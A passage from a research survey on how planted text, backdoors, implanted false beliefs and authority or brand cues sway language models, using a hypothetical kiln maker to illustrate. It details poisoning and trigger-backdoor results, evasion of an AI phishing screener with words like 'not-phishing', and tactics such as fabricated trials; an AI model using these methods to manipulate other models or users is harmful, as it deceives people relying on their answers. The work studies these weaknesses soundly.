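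In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) directly varied the share of false text about a subject. They continued training pretrained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using only texts about 52 facts. Some texts stated the correct answer, and the rest stated a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

| Share of texts that were false | How often models preferred the wrong answer |
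|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

When true and false texts were equally common, the models mostly kept the correct answer, perhaps because they had learned it in their original training. When nearly all the texts were false, they usually favored the wrong answer. With only false texts, the first visible shift came after about 100,000 tokens.

The two experiments are compatible if a claim competes mainly with other text that answers the same question. Few people write that Renault is better than Citroen for rough roads, so claims that Citroen is better have little competition. But a great deal of text names the world's largest airline, so another company's claim to be the largest has much more competition.

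Planted claims may also influence a model more when they are consistent with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers why models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer correct answers. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and errors that follow no pattern are hard to predict. A coherent set of false claims is easier to predict, so training alone would not filter it out.

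Arithmetic from the same paper shows how much agreement among texts can matter. If half the texts give the correct answer and the rest are split equally among N different errors, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. The same holds when the consistent answer is an advertisement. Suppose Pellworth wrote half the pages that name Europe's best kiln maker, and all of them name Pellworth. Independent potters wrote the other half, which are split equally among ten other firms. The model then gives Pellworth a probability of 0.5 and each of the other firms 0.05.

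A small share of a training corpus can be a large share of its text on a narrow subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, a widely used corpus, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The paper's supplement shows that medication names were among the rarest medical terms in the corpus, while terms related to depression and strokes were among the most common. An amount of false text that is negligible among text about depression could therefore exceed all the other text about an obscure drug.

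### Why 250 documents do not settle the matter

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The same 250 were enough even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

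The attack created a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each planted document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

A trigger phrase is rare by design, so almost no other text in the corpus gives the model a different way to continue after it. But the corpus contains many other texts about Boeing and Airbus, and these affect how the model answers a question about the two companies. Producing gibberish is also simpler to learn than a preference that should hold across questions about safety, comfort and price.

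The main experiment also did not include post-training, the step that removed most of the brand effect in Graf and colleagues' runs. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and its effect slowly weakened as they continued pretraining on clean text.

The gibberish attack succeeded in every model at 420,000 tokens. As a rough comparison, the brand experiments' closest models had 284,000 and 520,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by about 11 points before post-training and about 2 afterwards. The previous section's estimate of 190,000 pages, which assumes 250 documents, therefore applies to backdoors and may be far too low for brand preferences.

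Both lines of research suggest that the number of planted documents or tokens can matter more than their share of the corpus. If so, a larger corpus protects a model less than its smaller share of planted text would suggest.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

A model might prefer Pellworth in a two-way comparison but drop the claim as soon as a user questions it. Researchers have tested how firmly models hold false facts by implanting them. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false fact as true, and researchers then train an existing assistant on them.

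Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then checked whether the model used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept the claim when challenged. In one test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly held on to the more plausible facts and often argued back. When the researchers put a false fact in the model's instructions instead, the model used it but often gave it up under pressure.

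Beliefs in absurd claims were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A claim like "Pellworth is Europe's leading maker of studio kilns" is much more plausible than a new law of gravity, so a model's belief in it would probably be more stable.

Models typically began to adopt a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents for one fact cost about $80 with one model and $16 with another. The brand effect in pretraining flattened out at a number of tokens close to this threshold, but the conditions were very different. Half the documents in this extra training concerned the false fact, and no further post-training followed. A company's pages would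 be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and the model would still go through post-training afterward.

Slocum and colleagues also made the documents more diverse while keeping the number at 40,000. The model's direct answers changed little, but it used the false fact much more in related tasks. This fits the concern about repeated text, since 40,000 different pages about Pellworth would probably have a deeper effect than one press release copied 40,000 times.

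The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat. If the same is true of pretraining, a claim on Pellworth's own website could be nearly as effective as the same claim attributed to a museum, as long as enough pages repeated it. But this was one experiment, and it tested openly false facts rather than claims that benefit the organization making them.

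A model can use a fact in many situations without having a settled belief in it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role, or may treat the fact as true only in some contexts. Pellworth may not care about the difference if the model recommends its kilns either way, but it would if the model praised them in casual conversation and then expressed doubt when a user asked it to check the claim.

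Implanted claims can also fail to change later behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented exploiting flaws in training tasks as compatible with good behavior. The training was meant to keep the model from misbehaving more widely after it learned to exploit such flaws, but it failed to do so.

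### Little-known organizations

Graf and colleagues used only famous companies in their brand experiments. Most organizations are not famous, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that most subjects appear only rarely in web text. If nobody except Pellworth writes about Pellworth, the training data contains no competing claims about it. In that respect, its name resembles a backdoor trigger, a string of characters that occurs almost only in the planted text.

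The nearest evidence comes from a study by Slocum and colleagues, whose 24 false facts included some about events after the model's training data ended. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The training data contained no text that contradicted these claims, and the model adopted them readily. In a smaller model, the researchers could use patterns in the internal activity to separate most kinds of implanted false fact from true ones, but not this kind. But the model already treated many of the claims as plausible before it was trained on them, so the lack of contradicting text may not be the only reason for these results.

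In contrast, Churina and colleagues found that common and concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones. But the models had already been exposed to even the specialized facts, so this result may not apply to an unknown company, about which a model has no existing knowledge to override.

Training on false documents may also make a model worse at recognizing invented things. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether entities, including made-up ones such as the Ondari River, were real or fictional. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference. Such a model might also mistake an invented award or research institute for a real one, although a small number of promotional pages in a huge corpus would probably not have this effect.

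No published experiment appears to have planted promotional text about a little-known organization during pretraining. None of the experiments described here includes ordinary marketing prose in a training run of trillions of tokens, puts the model through the full post-training of a commercial assistant, and then checks whether it recommends the company. Such a test would be too expensive for most outside researchers, but a developer could add it to a training run it had already planned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large runs, at several poison rates, and measure which ones survive. A developer could do the same with web pages about an invented kiln maker, then ask the finished assistant which kiln to buy.

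## Which sources and organizations models already favor

Pellworth's web pages would reach a model that already favors some sources and companies over others. A *source preference* is a model's tendency to favor information or items because of the source attached to them. It can lead the model to give the same claim more weight on one website than on another. A similar preference for company names can lead it to rank a famous maker's kilns above Pellworth's even when the two are equally good.

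### An order among types of source

Schuster and colleagues tested models with invented facts and sources, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about 373 fictional entities. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as the location of a firm's headquarters, and asked whether answer A or B was right.

A model may lean toward one answer for reasons that have nothing to do with sources. The researchers therefore recorded the probability of answer A without sources, recorded it again with a source named for each table, and took the difference:

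source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

In a made-up example, table A lists a firm's opening year as 1988 and table B lists it as 1991. With no sources named, the model gives A a probability of 0.60. When the prompt credits table A to a government registry and table B to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.72, so the preference for the government source on this pair is 12 percentage points. If the same source labels raise A's probability from 0.45 to 0.49 on a second pair, the average preference is 8 points. The researchers averaged over all their pairs and showed each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first table would not look like a source preference.

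The 13 models largely agreed with each other. They generally favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, with no clear order between the last two. All 13 favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

Every model also favored a fact from a named source, even an unknown social media user, over a fact labeled "No source available". For Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, a government source had a 29.6-point advantage over no source but only a 3.4-point advantage over a social media user.

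Asking a model which sources are credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models named one source as more credible but favored the other when choosing between facts.

None of the sources in the experiment stood to gain from the answer, so the order does not show whether models discount a company's claims because the company benefits from them.

### When copies outweigh the source

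Schuster and colleagues presented models with one government table and opposing social media claims in three arrangements, and measured how far each arrangement shifted the models from their original preference. The preference for government sources reversed when the opposing table appeared twice.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift, in points | Answer the models then favored |
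|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 | Government |

The models responded mainly to the number of copies of a claim, even though two people who agree are usually better evidence than one person who says the same thing twice. Psychologists have found something similar in people, called the *illusory truth effect*, in which a claim seems more accurate to someone who has seen it before.

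This could help a company whose press release appears on several of the pages an assistant retrieves. But the copies in the experiment were identical, so the result may not extend to articles that make the same claim in different words.

The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original order.

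Retraining worked better. The researchers kept the original Gemma-3-4B as a fixed "teacher" and trained a copy of it, the "student", to lower

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D is zero if the two models give the same answer probabilities and grows as they diverge. The part weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The part weighted 0.8 trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as if the table had appeared once.

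The sources in training were newspapers and private individuals, while those in testing were governments and social media users. The retrained model also received an instruction to consider credibility. In tests that set a government source against a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In tests where the repeated claim came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

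These results come from one small model and one artificial task. The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would also have worked in that task. However, real pages that repeat a claim rarely match so exactly.

### Preferences for named sources

With real sources, a model can also draw on what it learned about them in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. In one test, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. If only the content mattered, the model would choose each outlet about half the time. The larger models had strong preferences that were similar across developers, while the smallest models had weak ones.

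The preferences depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons on health papers and 19% on computer vision papers. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. So a model's general opinion of Pellworth, if it had one, might not predict how it treats Pellworth's advice on glazes.

Models mostly treated an organization's name, web address and social media handle alike when these resembled each other. Among the exceptions, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of that X account. Its website address did not cause such a drop. If recognition depends on spelling, models can give a real organization less credit when its handle is unfamiliar. They can also give an impostor more credit when its handle looks familiar,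 and Khan and colleagues warn about this kind of impersonation.

Models were also inconsistent about credentials, often giving different amounts of credit to an outlet described as "K years old" and one "established in year Y", even when the two meant the same thing. So on Pellworth's website, "40 years old" could have a different effect than "established in 1986".

The researchers tested source preferences against real differences in content using news coverage of 3,855 events, with three articles per event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with them, so right-leaning articles did better under a left-leaning or centrist label. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened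 the preference.

### Agents that choose what to show

A search agent finds its own candidates, which differ in quality as well as source. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each agent wrote a search query, received up to ten results (each with a title, an excerpt and a web address) and chose which to present.

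An agent might choose Walmart's products often because they suit the request or appear near the top of the results. The researchers therefore compared items from different sites that another model, which could not see the source, judged to satisfy the same requirements. They also reran each list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position. They used these comparisons to calculate a preference score for each site. A score of +10 means that the agent is expected to choose the site's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average site.

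| Site | Type of request | Lowest score among the 12 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 | +27 |
| YouTube | Products | −35 | −12 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |
| Hilton's own site | Hotels | −7 | +31 |
| OpenReview | Research papers | +1 | +29 |

Of the sources in the table, Hilton's site comes closest to an organization's own claims. The Marriott and IHG websites were also among the 20 most common hotel sources. For each of the three hotel chains' sites, most models showed no statistically clear preference in either direction. These are famous companies, so the result may not hold for an unknown firm, but it gives no sign that agents routinely rate a page lower because the seller wrote it.

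An agent's preference for a site could override the quality of the match. The researchers compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only the cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. Agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favored site and the better item came from a disfavored one. They chose the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when they had no clear preference between the sites.

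The sites' items could still have differed in ways the list of requirements missed, so Song and colleagues hid web addresses and site names from 11 of the models and then restored them. Restoring them raised favored sites' average score by 5.8 points and lowered disfavored sites' average score by 5.9. For nine of the 11 models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

They also swapped the sources of two items without changing their titles or text. Agents chose the same product 19 to 65 points more often when it appeared to come from a favored site. The effect was smaller for hotels (2.5 to 24 points) and research papers (9 to 21 points). Pellworth might therefore do better selling its kilns through a marketplace that agents favor than rewriting its own product page.

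### How a source preference can form

Song and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that a model learns to use a site's name as a shortcut for judging quality. They invented pairs of shopping sites and used preference training to teach three models to choose the product that better met a request. They then had the models choose between equally good products. When a site had offered the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models chose it 70% to 75% of the time. When it had offered the better product in 20% of the examples, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. When the split was even, the models showed no preference.

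The same method weakened an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. Training on balanced examples reduced this to between 50% and 52%. The experiment shows that preference training can create or remove a source preference, but not that commercial models acquired theirs this way.

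The other explanation is that a model uses the site to fill in missing information. When a product's description omitted the price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favored site by saying that it usually had low prices. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models they tested chose the favored site less often, by 3 to 28 points.

Telling the models that the web address had no relation to the price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the disfavored retailer usually had low prices cut the favored site's share by 7 to 23 points, but this instruction replaces one assumption with another, and whoever writes it must know which site to help.

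Khan and colleagues' instruction to ignore outlets also failed, but in a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price made it choose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Both studies suggest that telling a model what to look for works better than telling it what to ignore.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgment

A model can give a poor source too much weight because it rates the source too highly, or because it rates the source correctly but doesn't use that rating. Better information about websites would address the first problem, but the second requires getting the model to apply the ratings it already produces.

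Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured both with a test called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked again. The 132 sites were real, and each had a reliability score that combined several outside ratings.

The models gave little weight to a claim's source when they revised a numerical answer. A model that answered 40 and was then told the figure was 60 would change its answer by about the same amount whether the claim came from a respected newspaper or a fringe website. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the size of the change correlated 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

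In another condition, the models had to rate the site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings correlated 0.41 with the outside scores, so they often misjudged the sites. The size of the change correlated 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so they used those ratings only in part. As a result of both, the change correlated 0.089 with the outside scores, which is better than without the instruction but still low.

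Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may weigh sources better, though Song and colleagues' results are not encouraging. Their study included several models from 2026, and within the Qwen and Llama families the newer models had stronger source preferences.

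Learn2Discern included only news sites. If the same gap exists for company websites, an assistant could correctly explain that Pellworth is a biased judge of its own kilns and then repeat Pellworth's claim that it makes the best ones.

### One known brand among nine unknown ones

A brand name can decide which product a model recommends when nothing else distinguishes the products. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to choose from lists of ten skincare products. One product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine came from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and active ingredient. The real brand won all 670 trials, when it would have won about 10% of them if the name made no difference.

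A perfect score shows that the preference is consistent but not that it is strong, because a model that uses the name only to break ties would also choose CeraVe every time. Chu and Hou measured the strength by making the invented product better in a head-to-head choice. When the invented product was clearly better, the real brand won only about 3% of the time.

A small advantage was often enough for the invented brand to win. With equal specifications, it won 4% to 6% of head-to-head choices. With the smallest advantage Chu and Hou tested, it won 64% to 80%, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They drew a straight line between these results to estimate that models would choose the two brands equally often if the invented one had 0.075 more stars, a 7.3% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews.

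The models behind these averages differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Larger rating advantages alone raised Claude's figure only to about 42.5%, still less than half.

Chu and Hou also report that product quality explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, list position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These shares partly reflect the study's design, which compared products of high, medium and low quality. Such a wide quality range leaves little variation for anything else to explain. For medium-quality products, the real brand ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average, and the invented brands ranked 5.6.

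An invented brand with the same specifications as its competitor won 73% of head-to-head choices when its description cited a made-up clinical trial. The models could not check the trial or the star ratings.

The models may have favored CeraVe in particular, or they may have avoided names they did not know. Chu and Hou argue against a general penalty for unknown names because a small advantage was enough to offset the preference for the known brand, and because the result varied with the known brand. In a follow-up test, an invented brand with the smallest rating advantage beat Duracell batteries 67% of the time but Anker cables only 43%. This variation suggests that the known brand matters. But the effect of a small advantage rules out only a large penalty, since a small penalty would also lead models to choose the known brand when the products were otherwise equal.

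### Brands in AI search answers

Real shopping answers draw on thousands of brands. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar to 80 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. They measured the popularity of 1,176 brands by how often people in Italy searched for them on Google.

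The AI search engines mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search did not reduce the advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of every 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it.

Popular brands might be better or easier to buy, and these figures cannot rule that out. They also include only brands that at least one engine mentioned at least five times in a sector, so they compare famous brands with less famous ones and provide little information about unknown ones.

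Web search does not help smaller brands, possibly in part because a model can name companies before it sees any results. Of the travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, 45% of the most popular fifth were already named in its first search query, compared with 7% of the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%.

A famous name doesn't help at every step of a search, though. Chu and Hou tested a simple system that retrieved products by how closely their descriptions matched the request. On average, it placed the real brand 8.5th out of 10. When the system passed only five ordinary descriptions to the model, the real brand was never among them.

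Monaco and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of names from that of content. They asked four models to rank five real product pages and changed the names on one of them. That page's average position was 3.21 with its real brand and product names, and 0.44 positions lower, at 3.65, when both were invented. Inventing only the product name lowered it by only 0.14, so most of the drop came from the brand.

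A brand's popularity mattered less than whether the brand was real. When the researchers put other companies' names on the page, the difference in rank between a more popular brand and a less popular one was within the margin of error. But the less popular real brand ranked 0.19 positions above the invented one. Rewriting the page in a clearer or more authoritative style, with the same facts, raised its rank by only about 0.02 positions.

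The loss of 0.44 positions looks small compared with Chu and Hou's 670 wins out of 670, probably because the pages contained the full product text, so the models had much more than a name to compare.

### Reliability or familiarity

Preferring well-known sources and brands would be reasonable if they were also more reliable. But if models simply favor what they have read about most often, a company could gain an advantage by publishing more about itself. The experiments support parts of both explanations.

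Some model preferences track reliability. Ranking a government registry above a random social media account is a sensible default, and a medical journal should be preferred on health but not on computer vision. Song and colleagues found that sites whose items more often met users' requirements tended to have higher scores.

Models can also use a source's track record when given one. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six gave the better forecaster's new forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence on a 100-point scale. But search results seldom come with a log of the publisher's past accuracy.

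Familiarity alone cannot explain the results. Shopping agents avoided Facebook and YouTube, which are among the best-known websites in the world. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora, and the counts did not predict the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but high rankings.

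Models probably absorb reputations from what people write, including what each site is good for. These reputations are only loosely related to accuracy, as the low correlations in Learn2Discern show. An unknown name is at a further disadvantage, which is largest when there is little else to compare.

The two explanations lead to different strategies for a newcomer like Pellworth. If models favored reliability, Pellworth would need a record that outsiders could confirm, and calling itself a leading maker would help little. If they favored familiarity, Pellworth would benefit from getting its name onto as many pages as possible, even pages that nobody believed, and would have an advantage over an equally good firm that published less.

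The experiments with brands suggest a cheaper strategy: publishing prices, specifications and ratings. When these details are missing, a model relies on what it already associates with a name, and it may associate nothing with Pellworth. When it has details to compare, a new firm can beat a famous one by being slightly better. But a firm can do the same with made-up figures, because the models in these experiments accepted the numbers in a product description as true.

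## What a claim of authority does to a model's judgment

Many claims on company websites contain words such as "official", "certified" or "award-winning" but no figures. Researchers measure the effect of these words alone by putting them directly into a model's input, without a search engine, and changing as little else as possible.

### Web addresses that vouch for themselves

Anyone can register an unused web address that contains the word "official". *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) tested how such words affect a model that screens addresses for *phishing*, in which a site imitates a company to steal passwords or money.

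The researchers invented an address for each of 64 real brands by misspelling the brand's name and adding "developer-test". Pellworth, for example, might become "pelworth-developer-test". They then added one of ten claims. Five denied a risk, such as "not-phishing" and "not-impersonating". The other five claimed approval: "official", "verified", "authorized", "approved" and "certified". Five models saw one address at a time, with no web page or ownership record, and decided whether to raise an alert. The researchers treated every invented address as an imitation, so they counted an alert as the right decision.

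Any extra word makes an address longer and odder, which could itself change the decision. Each claim therefore had a control word with the same number of characters and hyphens, such as "not-archived" for "not-phishing" and "optional" for "official". The effect of the claims is the *alert-rate gap*:

gap = alert rate with control words − alert rate with claims

If a model flags 80% of addresses with control words and 60% of addresses with claims, the gap is 20 percentage points in the attacker's favor. A negative gap means the model flags addresses with claims more often than those with control words. Chiba and colleagues collected 622,080 judgments, using 18 versions of the prompt and placing the words at two positions in the address.

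When the prompt named the imitated brand and gave its real address, denials of risk cut Llama 3.3 70B's alert rate from 90.2% to 44.8%. The drop varied by denial, from 16.4 points for "not-phishing" to 92.2 points for "not-impersonating".

In a prompt that didn't mention the brand, "not-phishing" cut Llama's alerts by 73.4 points compared with the neutral control label "daily-record", but raised them by 2.3 points compared with the control "not-archived". Almost all of the apparent benefit came from something the two "not-" phrases share rather than from the denial of phishing.

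### Why "official" can make a model more suspicious

Words of approval, such as "official", had the opposite effect on the same model. When the prompt gave neither the brand nor its address, Llama flagged 32.3% of addresses with control words and 98.0% of those with approval words, a gap of −65.6 points.

Chiba and colleagues do not explain this. Models may have learned to associate "official" with fraud, because impostors have more reason than real companies to put the word in a web address. Another possible reason is that an address containing "developer-test" could belong to a harmless test site, but adding "official" makes the address a claim to represent the brand.

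The next table shows how the brand's name and true address changed the gap, using the same task wording and word position throughout.

| Model | Denials, no brand details | Denials, true address given | Approval words, no brand details | Approval words, true address given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +8.6 | +45.3 | −65.6 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +32.7 | 0.0 | −7.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +64.2 | +23.8 | −18.4 | −3.3 |
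| Gemma 3 4B | +57.8 | +32.7 | −5.2 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.4 | +2.2 | −17.0 | −0.5 |

Giving models the true address nearly eliminated the effect of approval words, which makes sense because any address that differs from the real one is suspect, whatever else it contains. Gemma 27B also stopped responding to denials and flagged every invented address.

Llama was easier to mislead with denials when it had the true address, at least by this measure. It flagged 90.2% of the control addresses with the true address but only 15.9% without it, which left few alerts for denials to remove in the second case.

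When asked directly, the models recalled the correct address for 54 to 61 of the 64 brands, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why the details helped. The models apparently did not make full use of this information until the prompt supplied it.

Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the gap. When the prompt gave only the brand's name, Llama's gap for denials was 23.3, 50.9 or 64.5 points, depending on how the task was worded. Splitting the address into labeled parts reduced Llama's 45.3-point gap to 19.8 but raised Gemma 12B's from 23.8 to 51.9. A developer would have to test the exact model and prompt they planned to use.

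### Trusting a source and agreeing with a user

Developers increasingly train assistants not to agree with users just to please them, but this training may not help when a false claim comes from a document. Kumar and Chopra tested the two situations separately in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026).

Eight models answered trivia questions, then answered them again with a note attributing a particular wrong answer to "the verified source". The *flip rate* is the share of initially correct answers that a model changed to the suggested wrong one. On a separate set of 1,024 questions, the researchers compared this note with one from a user who claimed to be an expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

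| Model | Flip rate with "verified source" | Rise in wrong answers, source | Rise in wrong answers, user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models had flip rates between 44.9% and 82.9%, and the user influenced them nearly as much as the source did. Gemini-3.1-Pro shows that a model can resist such notes. However, the researchers could score only about 77% of its replies, and they do not explain the result.

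The comparison is not quite fair to users, because "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". A stricter test kept the wording of the claim the same and changed only the description of the speaker. Three models still followed the wrong answer 20 to 50 points more often when the prompt called the speaker "a verified expert source".

Nobody had verified anything in these experiments. The word "verified" was part of the note, just as "certified" is part of Pellworth's website. The strength of the wording also mattered, since in all five open models a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and a "verified source" flipped the most.

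Kumar and Chopra also compared the models' internal activity with and without each kind of note, found one pattern linked to sources and another linked to users, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. Training a model to agree less with users could therefore leave much of its trust in sources intact. Removing the source pattern is not yet a usable defense, because the researchers did not test whether a model without it could still learn from a correct source.

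### Students, residents and physicians

A claim can also seem authoritative because it is attributed to a type of expert. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions in math, law and medicine. Each question came with either no hint or one line stating which answer a person "thinks" is correct. That person had one of four levels of expertise, and the hint could be right or wrong.

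The clearest pattern came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a medical exam. It scored 54.3% without hints. The table shows how its score changed, in percentage points.

| Who gave the hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

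A wrong hint from a physician reduced the model's score to 18.7%, which is worse than guessing among four answers. The model also became more confident. Even correct hints from students lowered its score, perhaps because it treated a junior person's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer.

Not every model followed this pattern neatly. On the same exam, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18.1 points higher when a first-year student gave it a *wrong* hint, and 6.3 points lower when a physician did. More expertise still made the wrong hint more harmful, but a wrong hint shouldn't improve a score. The method may be partly responsible. The researchers measured the probability of each answer letter without letting the model write anything first, and an extra line in the prompt may have changed how well some models handled that format.

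This also weakens the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, because these models didn't get to work through the problem before answering, which they normally do. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading commercial assistants either.

Expert-sounding prose may affect models in a similar way to an expert's title. Mammen and colleagues measured how the models' internal activity differed between correct answers written like a professor's and correct answers written like a high-school student's, with no titles in the text. When they subtracted this difference during the medical test, physicians' wrong hints misled the models less. Pellworth might therefore gain some authority by writing like a ceramics engineer. It probably wouldn't gain much in a product ranking, since Monaco and colleagues found that a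 more authoritative style barely changed a page's rank.

### Authority combined with evidence

A prestigious source may also have good evidence, and a model should respond to that evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied prestige and evidence separately. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each then read a counterclaim it had written earlier and rated the original claim again.

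The prompt attributed the counterclaim to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4). It also described one of four kinds of evidence, from a 24-person pilot study (level 1) to a replicated trial with 8,200 participants (level 4). The researchers calculated

trust elasticity = points moved toward the counterclaim / (authority level × evidence level)

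Suppose a model moves two points after the World Health Organization cites the pilot study. Its score is 2 / (4 × 1) = 0.5. If the model moves just as far after the Reddit user cites the same study, the score is 2 / (1 × 1) = 2. A high score means that a weak source or weak evidence was enough to move the model, so the score does not measure how much authority moves it.

Claims of authority hardly changed the models' judgments of clearly false statements, such as that vaccines cause autism, with average scores from 0.02 to 0.26. The averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 for exaggerated statements with some truth in them, and from 0.14 to 0.73 for reasonable statements in absolute language. Most self-published claims of status, such as "Europe's leading maker", are more like the last two groups because they are seldom absurd.

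Authority could also compensate for poor evidence. GPT-4o moved further for a professor or the World Health Organization than for a Reddit user or dietitian in about 75% of comparisons where the evidence was weak. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was about 34%, possibly because it was so easily persuaded. The Reddit user with the pilot study was enough to move it on six of the 12 claims.

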